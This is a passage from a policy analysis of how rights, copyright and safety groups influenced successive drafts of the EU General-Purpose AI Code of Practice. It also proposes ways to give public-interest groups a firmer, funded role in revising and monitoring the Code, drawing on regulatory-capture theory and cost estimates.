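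The third draft also restricted complaints. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* explains that rights-holders could previously complain about unauthorised use of their works in training, but could now complain only about breaches of the copyright section. An author who found her novel in a dataset would first have to work out which commitment the company had broken. The European Writers' Council wanted companies to disclose every title they had used, which would have made such complaints much easier, but it did not get this.

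Public-interest groups did not all want stricter copyright rules. Communia (2024), which campaigns for the rights of people who use and share creative works, opposed a first-draft duty to prevent models from producing output similar to protected works, because it feared that companies would also block lawful uses. In *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025), Communia welcomed the third draft's improvements for developers of open-source models but regretted that the chairs had toned down the copyright chapter's ambitions. A weaker clause that was a defeat for the European Writers' Council could therefore be a partial success for Communia.

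### Outside evaluation

The first draft would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. The chairs had not yet said how much testing was sufficient or who could do it.

The second draft of the code reported that some participants wanted stricter requirements for outside testing, while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers said that too few qualified evaluators existed and feared that outside testing would become a form of official approval before release. Other participants insisted that testing be compulsory.

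The chairs' compromise required outside evaluation of a risk if the provider could not show that its model was at least as safe as those already on the market, or if it lacked the necessary expertise. A provider that searched in good faith but found no suitable evaluator could test the model itself and explain why.

Under the second draft, testing would have been less common than under the first, but better. The second draft set rules on evaluators' independence, skills and access to the model, and barred providers from punishing them for unwelcome results. Providers could still disagree with an evaluator, as long as they recorded the disagreement in their report to the Office.

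The third draft weakened outside evaluation indirectly. As the joint letter pointed out, evaluators would examine only risks that the provider had identified. This was also true in the second draft, but providers then had to include discrimination among those risks. The third draft made that optional, so a provider that left discrimination out would also have kept it from outside evaluators.

The final Code still requires outside evaluation but allows exceptions similar to those in the December 2024 draft, so it adopts neither the voluntary commitment some providers wanted nor the strict one some groups wanted.

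The chairs also dropped the performance indicators from the second draft. One would have measured whether independent evaluators got access to a released model within 30 days of asking. In the third draft, the chairs told participants not to expect any such indicators in the final text. Dropping them affected every chapter and makes the Office's work harder, because a missed deadline is easier to prove than inadequate cooperation.

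### Why it is hard to say who caused a change

Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to become an optional risk in the code, and in the next draft it did. The timing makes it plausible that their lobbying worked, but the chairs may have had other reasons. The AI Office had already suggested in the second draft that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines instead. The chairs may also have become convinced by the narrower reading of the Act. The identical wording in the two companies' papers suggests that they coordinated, but it doesn't show that the chairs followed them.

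The return of fundamental rights is just as hard to explain. Civil society groups asked for it, and so did the people who had negotiated the law. The chairs had good reason to listen especially to members of the European Parliament, who could cause problems for the Commission if the Code departed from the Act. But rights groups may have influenced the Code indirectly by persuading some of those members to write.

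The chairs also heard most requests through several channels. They read written comments, met national governments and, between the first two drafts, presented their work to a European Parliament working group, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

In the second draft, the chairs gave reasons for their decisions in short boxes after many of the commitments. For example, they dropped a rule that a company's report to the Office must match the one it uses internally, because respondents warned that legal departments might then restrict staff research into risks. But they attributed this warning only to "some respondents". The European Commission attributed the improvements in the third draft to feedback in general, and the European Partnership for Democracy found little evidence that the chairs had used civil society's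 comments in any substantial way.

Civil society's influence is even harder to see when it prevents a change, because nobody can observe the Code that the chairs would have written without it. If only providers had taken part, outside evaluation might have become voluntary, or it might have stayed a requirement because Bengio and the other scientists among the chairs thought it necessary.

Better evidence would be a distinctive request from a single group that appeared in the next draft with an explanation from the chairs. CDT's request to remove two words was specific enough to serve as a test, but the words stayed in.

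### Rights groups and safety groups

Groups such as 5Rights, Article 19 and CDT wanted providers to examine a wide range of harms to people's rights. The Future Society, Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute focus more on the dangers, including catastrophic ones, of the most capable models.

By contrast, the catastrophic risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control stayed on the compulsory list from the first draft to the final Code. The main change was that the second draft moved automated AI research, which could speed up the development of dangerous models, from its own entry into the one on loss of human oversight.

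Safety groups had an easier task because their demands were closer to what companies were already doing, so they were not necessarily better at lobbying. Leading companies already had frameworks for managing several of the catastrophic risks, and a duty to examine those risks therefore required less new work. According to the joint letter, Meta's and Google's frameworks omitted bias and discrimination.

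The two kinds of group still worked together. The Future Society and Pour Demain signed the joint letter on fundamental rights and child protection for reasons of their own. A provider that may choose which risks to examine can also limit what outside evaluators and officials see, which matters to anyone who wants independent checks.

### Staying or leaving

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders warned about deepfakes, propaganda and the false information that language models regularly produce. It had withdrawn from drafting the code by the end of April 2025.

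The text had already begun to move away from its concerns. In the first draft, the entry on manipulation covered misinformation and loss of trust in the media. The second draft changed this to "large-scale, harmful manipulation". The final Code defines the risk as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". That definition covers a propaganda campaign, but it does not really fit a chatbot that invents news stories because it is unreliable, since nobody is using the chatbot to mislead people.

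Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, and for a single organisation that was probably the better choice. The Commission could still point to about 1,000 participants after Reporters Without Borders left, whereas without Meta's signature the code lacked a major provider. An organisation that leaves also gives up its chance to correct a bad clause.

A joint departure would have been harder to ignore. The letter's 16 signatories wrote that "There has to be a limit to compromise", but did not threaten to leave if the chairs went beyond it. Such a threat would have been risky for them, because the chairs might have finished the Code with the providers alone.

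### Verdicts on the final Code

Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, told IAPP that members had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He said providers had also obtained important concessions, so they had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

Benifei also joined Axel Voss, Michael McNamara and other members in a much angrier letter. They complained of last-minute removals of public transparency rules and of weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. They added that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted the Parliament on the changes. This resembles Nemitz and Oueslati's accusation about exclusive access. "Reportedly" suggests that the members relied on other people's accounts, so their letter adds political weight to the accusation but little new evidence.

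WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, had criticised the third draft and was more positive about the final text. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS's policy manager Bruna Martins dos Santos called the final text a "welcome and more balanced version", but still thought that the private sector's interests had come before civil society's requests. WITNESS regretted the lack of a more robust requirement for third-party evaluation, but also praised the Code for requiring independent testing and audits. These statements are hard to reconcile unless WITNESS meant that the requirement exists but has too many exceptions, which would be a fair description.

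The European Partnership for Democracy called the Code a possible "missed opportunity". It welcomed the references to democratic processes and harmful manipulation but found them too vague to protect elections. It wanted a separate risk category for civic discourse and elections, as in the Digital Services Act, with specific threats such as fake voice calls that discourage people from voting. The criticism is also convincing from an enforcement perspective, because officials can more easily check whether a provider tested for fake calls than whether it considered risks to democracy.

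The Computer and Communications Industry Association was also dissatisfied. It found the Code too prescriptive and said the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse, though it acknowledged that the safety measures were more streamlined. Complaints from both sides do not prove that the Code is balanced, because each side had a reason to sound disappointed before the Commission and the member states endorsed the text.

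### The dispute over energy figures

A member of the European Parliament has challenged a less prominent provision of the Code, on energy consumption. The AI Act requires providers to keep information about their models' energy consumption up to date, but the Code seems to exempt them in some cases. In the first draft, the chairs wanted providers to document how they assess consumption, including the energy used and its sources.

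If a provider does not know how much electricity the computers it used consumed, for example because it rented them, Annex XI of the Act allows it to base the figure on the computing resources used for the model. An exemption that let providers omit the figure would therefore be hard to reconcile with the Act.

The member first asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, then opened an inquiry, according to her office. She asked the Commission to address the energy question and to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code and how it would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act. She requested a first meeting by 20 March 2026.

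No result of the inquiry is publicly known. The question about an implementing act now matters much less, because the amended Article 56 provides for a published assessment instead.

The Commission's answer about individual clauses matters beyond energy. If it can only accept or reject the whole Code, it will probably have to leave a faulty clause in place, since rejecting three chapters over one line in a form would be unreasonable. Providers should still be careful about relying on such a clause. The chairs' drafts had signatories recognise that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Office could ask a signatory for the energy figure anyway.

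## How codes of practice can give public-interest groups a firmer role

Public-interest groups could comment on drafts of the Code because the AI Office let them, and the Office could run the next revision differently. A review is due by 2027, so there is time to settle who may take part and on what terms. There are good theoretical reasons to give these groups firmer rights, and the EU has tried several ways of including them in other codes and in technical standards.

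### Why a third party makes capture harder

The best-known argument comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. They propose "tripartism", in which a public-interest group gets the same information as the regulator, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with a firm, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

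*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) addresses a dilemma about regulatory capture. Officials who deal with the same firm for years may learn to trust it, and then the firm reports its problems early and the officials don't punish every slip. But the same closeness makes it easier to overlook a serious breach. The paper points out that the usual remedies for capture, such as rotating staff or limiting officials' discretion, also get in the way of useful cooperation. The six-year limit on contracts at the AI Office gives officials less time to grow close to a company, but also less time to learn when they can believe it.

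The article uses a game between a firm and a regulator to show what a third party changes. The firm either complies with the spirit of the rules or evades them, and the regulator is either flexible or strict. The points below are invented, but their ranking matches the game's.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm 4, regulator 4 | Firm 0, regulator 5 |
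| **Firm evades** | Firm 5, regulator 0 | Firm 2, regulator 2 |

A regulator that cares only about its own points is strict whatever the firm does. The firm expects this and evades, so each gets 2 points when cooperation would have given each 4. Repeated dealings can fix this, because each side can punish the other next time. With these numbers, cooperation can last if both sides value the next encounter at more than a third of the present one. Cooperation is harder to sustain when another encounter looks unlikely, for example because the firm may leave the market.

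Capture means that officials start to give some weight to the firm's points as well as their own. The firm moves first and knows how the officials will react.

| Weight on the firm's points | Reaction to a firm that complies | Reaction to a firm that evades | Firm's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Strict (5 against 4) | Strict (2 against 0) | Evade |
| 30% | Flexible (4 against 3.5) | Strict (2 against 1.5) | Comply |
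| 50% | Flexible (4 against 2.5) | Flexible (2.5 against 2) | Evade |

A little sympathy for the firm therefore helps everyone, and Ayres and Braithwaite accept that some capture is desirable. But at 50%, the officials no longer punish evasion, and the firm takes advantage of them.

A public-interest group can change this by making collusion less attractive to officials, for instance by showing a parliamentary committee that they ignored a breach. If that takes one point away from the officials, going easy on a firm that evades the rules is worth 1.5 to them instead of 2.5. Being strict is worth 2, so they punish the firm, which makes complying the better choice for it.

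But the group has to know which kind of leniency it is seeing. If it attacks officials who are rightly flexible with a compliant firm, their payoff in the middle row falls by the same one point, from 4 to 3. Strictness would give them 3.5, so they become strict and cooperation breaks down. The group therefore needs the regulator's information and a seat in the negotiations, because if it sees only the outcome, it may mistake a sensible compromise for a corrupt one.

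The firm could try to win over the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that other groups must therefore be able to take its place, or join in, when they suspect something. One of the two writers had seen this work at an Australian consumer federation in the early 1980s. The federation had people on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It declined some other invitations "for the time being" but asked for drafts and minutes, so those committees knew it could still turn up. A small organisation can therefore have some influence without attending every meeting, as long as it receives the drafts and minutes.

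The article does not test the theory and calls for others to find out where it holds. In *Responsive regulation*, on his website, Braithwaite is much more categorical and expects money to capture and corrupt regulation wherever there is no third party. The game supports only the weaker claim that an informed outsider can make capture less profitable.

### Alarms save searching, but someone has to answer them

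McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, studied the related problem of how the US Congress oversees government agencies. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare summarise the two kinds of oversight they contrast. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress monitors agencies itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, which is costly. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor the agency and report trouble.

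The same contrast applies to the AI Office and the companies it supervises. Officials are on patrol when they read every provider's safety report, while a novelist raises an alarm when she reports that a model reproduces pages of her book. She may well notice the problem long before an official would. Groups can also raise alarms about the Office itself, as they did in their open letters, which is closer to what McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind.

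With alarms, outsiders do the searching, but officials still have to sort and check the reports. If the Office received 200 reports a year and spent a day on each, then another 15 days on each of the 20 most serious, it would need 500 working days, or two and a half full-time officials. With fewer people, it would have to leave some reports unanswered, and groups would probably stop sending them.

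Outsiders can also warn only about what they can see. They may notice a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice, but not a test log that a company left out of its report. Some will exaggerate to get attention, so officials need evidence they can check. A company that knows critics will read its safety report may also write a blander one. The Office therefore still needs to carry out its own inspections, and it should use outsiders' warnings to decide what to inspect next.

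### Objections to giving groups more power

Public-interest groups are unelected and have interests of their own. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticises Ayres and Braithwaite for underestimating the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their proposals would make regulation serve the public better. Donors are an obvious concern in AI policy. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, which both fund AI safety work. Their criticism of the AI Act may still be right, but a group with a formal role should have to disclose such funding.

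Ayres and Braithwaite discuss two ways to choose groups more democratically. Political parties could state in their manifestos which organisations they would recognise, or citizens could receive vouchers that direct public money to the groups they prefer. Neither seems realistic for a code on AI models. Giving fixed-term seats to several groups that disagree with each other would be more practical. Communia and the European Writers' Council, for example, would watch each other as well as the companies.

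Businesses can also act as watchdogs. The article's examples from American standard-setting include insurers that wanted fewer losses and gas utilities whose employees had to face accident victims. Firms that build on other companies' models have a similar interest in learning about defects, although they may care much less about discrimination or copyright.

Many public-interest groups lack technical knowledge, which is a better reason to fund them than to exclude them. Some already have it, such as SaferAI, which knows a lot about evaluating models. But SaferAI also works for the Office under contract, so it would be an awkward choice for a seat whose holder is supposed to criticise the Office.

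Involving more parties can slow the work down, because a thousand participants cannot meet at short notice as a handful of representatives can. But a small group soon looks exclusive. Ayres and Braithwaite note that the US Environmental Protection Agency's negotiations with industry and outside groups were generally well received but were still criticised as a "closed shop". The Commission could limit this problem by letting everyone else see the drafts and comment by a fixed date.

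Confidentiality is the most serious objection. An outsider should not see model weights, or test results that explain how to make a pathogen. American energy regulation offers a precedent for sharing ordinary business secrets. *Reviewing Representatives*, from California's utilities regulator (CPUC), records a group of energy producers' claim that parties before the federal regulator can name representatives to see confidential data that their colleagues may not. The producers were arguing for access of their own, so they had a reason to present the arrangement favourably.

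A rights group's representative could read a provider's risk report on similar terms. She could not tell her own organisation what was in it, but she could tell the Office if, for example, the analysis of discrimination relied on a single test in English. Her feedback would be useful even if nobody else learned of it.

### Three existing designs

The EU has experience with several ways of including outside groups in codes and standards.

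| | Disinformation code since 2022 | European technical standards | Code on AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Signatories, including civil society groups | Technical committees, with experts mostly from industry | Independent experts, after comments from participants |
| Who sees documents | Signatories see working papers; the public sees companies' reports | Committee members, including recognised public-interest organisations | Participants and the public see the published drafts |
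| Who pays | Mostly the signatories themselves | The EU funds certain organisations | Mostly the participants themselves |
| Who monitors | The Commission, a permanent task force and auditors | Authorities that enforce the underlying law | The AI Office, national authorities and, for EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor |

#### The disinformation code

Online platforms and advertising associations drafted the first EU code of practice on disinformation in 2018. Media organisations, civil society groups and academics sat on a separate Sounding Board, which could only give its opinion. The Board said that the text had no clear commitments, measurable objectives or means of enforcement, and that it did not amount to self-regulation. The first companies still signed the code in October.

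The 2022 version added fact-checkers and civil society groups, which were among its first 34 signatories and joined a permanent task force that the Commission chairs. Reporters Without Borders also signed, but it later withdrew from the drafting of the general-purpose AI Code. The new text had many measurable indicators, which the Sounding Board had criticised the old one for lacking. The Commission had also asked for such indicators in 2021, so the new signatories were not solely responsible for them.

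Civil society's involvement in the EU's disinformation code did not stop Twitter, now X, from withdrawing in 2023. Since July 2025 the code has counted as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, and independent auditors have to check whether the largest platforms keep their commitments. A civil society group that finds a broken commitment can therefore cite an audit as well as its own research, though the platforms pay the auditors.

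#### Technical standards

A 2012 EU regulation requires CEN and CENELEC, the two private bodies responsible for most European standards, to encourage participation by consumers, workers, environmental groups and small firms. It also allows the EU to fund organisations that represent these interests, such as the consumer organisation ANEC. These organisations receive drafts and argue their case in the technical committees, but only the national standards bodies vote.

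Article 56 of the AI Act sets out who may take part in drafting codes of practice, but it contains no rules on money, minutes or access to drafts. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, slightly overstate the gap when they write that no EU legislation regulates how codes are developed. They want the Commission to write official guidelines before the next code, to make the process more transparent and the representation of interests fairer.

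The standards model also has a gap, since its four funded categories do not include digital rights or AI safety. Standards may eventually replace the Code, so if the Commission does nothing, groups such as Article 19 could spend years improving the Code and then have no funded place on the committee writing its successor. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's involvement in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI agents.

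#### The code on AI-generated content

The Commission ran another drafting process in 2025 and 2026, for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Shortly before 2 August 2026 it published a first list of more than 180 signatories. The general-purpose Code has 22, counting xAI. Many more organisations can sign the newer code because it is open to any that use AI to make certain kinds of content, as well as to the companies that develop the tools, so the difference in numbers is weak evidence of quality.

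Civil society groups have no special status among the signatories. Under the European Commission's signing rules, a senior executive signs on behalf of a provider or a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system). A human rights group that publishes AI-generated videos could presumably sign as a deployer, but it would take on duties without gaining a right to supervise anyone else.

The text also became more flexible during drafting. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* (2026) lists several measures that were compulsory in the first draft but optional in the final version, including disclosing where content comes from and providing tools for forensic detection. The change on detection had a technical reason, since the tools are not yet mature enough, as the final code acknowledges. The shift still resembles what happened to discrimination in the general-purpose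 Code. Outsiders can judge such changes only if the drafters explain them.

### What exists for the general-purpose Code now

Companies and officials use the Signatory Taskforce to continue working out what the Code means. Werner (2026) reports in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that any signatory can join and that most have. Members may comment on draft guidance, but their comments do not replace public consultations. The Office has promised to register the meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality.

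Werner compares the Taskforce to the one for disinformation, which civil society groups could join by signing the disinformation code. However, only model providers can sign the general-purpose Code. The Taskforce may gather views from third parties, but an outside group will be heard only if the members or the Office want to hear it.

The Taskforce has to meet only once a year, but it held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a discussion of "marginal-risk clauses", which let a company change its safety approach when competitors release more dangerous models. The Office stressed that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A safety group would have had reason to ask who decides that the circumstances are exceptional. Rights-holders had a direct interest in the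 other main topic, how companies must inform them about web crawlers.

The Office published its account of the meeting on 3 August, 17 days after it took place, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). That is fairly quick, but outsiders learned what was discussed only after the companies had heard the Office's view and had a chance to answer it. The article argues that such meetings reveal, long before the first fine, which reading of the Code will prevail. If that is right, a group that helped to draft a clause also has good reason to care how it is interpreted.

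The Commission's more formal guidance includes *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers Commitment 8, under which companies must decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. It divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and includes a detailed checklist. Companies will probably treat the checklist as the practical meaning of the commitment, so public-interest groups could achieve more in an hour commenting on it than in a day working on the Code itself.

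The AI Act's Advisory Forum gives civil society a more secure seat, although it covers a much wider subject. Under Article 67, the Commission appoints members from industry, small firms, civil society and academia, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, ENISA and three standards bodies are permanent members. The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, and it can write opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. Laura Lázaro Cabrera's election as one of its chairs gives a digital rights group some say over its agenda. But the Forum has no right to see companies' safety reports, and the Office does not have to follow its advice.

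#### Revising the Code

The next revision of the Code is the best opportunity to change this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Office will review the Code at least every two years, send updates to the signatories and invite them to sign again. Each revision therefore gives providers another chance to threaten not to sign.

Public-interest groups can use the law to argue for a firmer role. Article 56, as quoted by Taylor Wessing (2025), says the Office and the AI Board must aim to ensure that codes take "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties, including affected persons". They must also regularly monitor whether codes achieve their objectives. Both duties would be hard to carry out well if they spoke only to the signatories.

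WITNESS wants civil society and academics to help update the Code, and supports a proposal to update its three chapters separately. Separate updates would let the Office correct the list of systemic risks without reopening the dispute over copyright. A small group could also follow only the chapter it knows about. But three separate processes would need more meetings, and large companies could more easily staff them all.

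Torchio and Goodger propose changes to the Code's content. They want providers to send the Office interim reports before releasing a model. They also want the Code to name discrimination explicitly and restore the whistleblower protection that the chairs removed from the final text. They thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for contributing to their brief, which therefore overlaps with what those groups were already asking for.

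### What the main reforms would cost

Most proposals for a firmer role involve funding participants, giving them equal access to minutes and drafts, publishing reasons for changes, and including them in monitoring. All of these measures take up staff time, and the AI Office has little to spare. The estimates below are for a year in which the Code is being revised, and every number in them is an assumption.

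| Reform | Work for the Office | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Paid participation | 40 applications and 10 grants, at 2 days each | 100 |
| Minutes and drafts | 20 meetings, at 2 days each | 40 |
| Reasons for changes | 20 major changes in each of 3 drafts, at 1 day each | 60 |
| Seat in monitoring | 4 meetings at 5 days, 5 background checks at 3 days, 36 edited reports at 2 days | 107 |
| **Total** | | **307** |

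At 200 working days a year, this work would take about one and a half people, or roughly 2% of the 71 staff in the two enforcement units. In other years the Office would not need the 100 days for minutes and reasons, and about one official could do the rest.

**Paid participation** would probably make the biggest difference, because a group without staff can make little use of its other rights. Several American states pay outside groups that take part in decisions about electricity and gas. The Environmental Defense Fund's *How Intervenor Compensation Strengthens Utility Decision-Making* argues that good programmes give regulators better evidence, broaden participation and help to manage long-term costs. The Fund takes part in such proceedings itself, so it is not a neutral source.

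In California, groups claim their costs after the decision and must show that they made a substantial contribution. This rewards good arguments, but an organisation with no savings cannot wait a year for its money, so the Commission could pay part of the grant in advance. Ten half-time experts paid at the Commission's own rate for contract staff would cost about €505,000 a year, which is less than the Office spends each year on its outside contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Someone other than the AI Office should choose the recipients, because a group will hesitate to criticise the officials who decide on its next grant.

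**Equal access to minutes and drafts** is the reform that is easiest to carry out and to defend, since the Office had already promised minutes of the provider workshops. Torchio and Goodger report that experts in the working groups noticed a distinct lack of transparency only from around the third draft, so the rule has to cover the last months in particular. If the Commission shows a late version to one company, it should send the same version to everyone on the same day. The Australian federation's experience suggests that groups would benefit even if they read only some of what they received.

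**Published reasons** would show participants whether anyone had considered their arguments. The chairs gave some reasons in the second draft, but they attributed most views to unnamed participants. Answering every comment would take far too long, so the Office could require reasons only for changes that remove a requirement or make it optional, and name the organisations that asked for them. A company that wanted discrimination taken off the compulsory list would then have to ask publicly. Some companies might lobby by telephone instead, so the rule would have to cover calls and meetings as well as written comments.

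Giving public-interest groups a role in monitoring the Code comes closest to what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. This role matters because the European Commission (2025) has announced that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. The Office could start by opening part of each Taskforce meeting to five outside representatives and sending them the agenda in advance. Companies could still discuss security problems in the closed part. Sharing edited safety reports would take more work and should wait until the Office has vetted the representatives and agreed confidentiality terms.

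None of these reforms would give public-interest groups the right to take a company to court, the strongest of the three powers in *Responsive Regulation*, and the EU's legislators are unlikely to grant it soon. A right to a reply would be a modest substitute. The Office already has four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a suspected infringement by an AI system, and it could give recognised groups the same answer about models. If it received 30 well-documented alerts a year and each took five days, the extra work would take 150 days, or three-quarters of one official's time.
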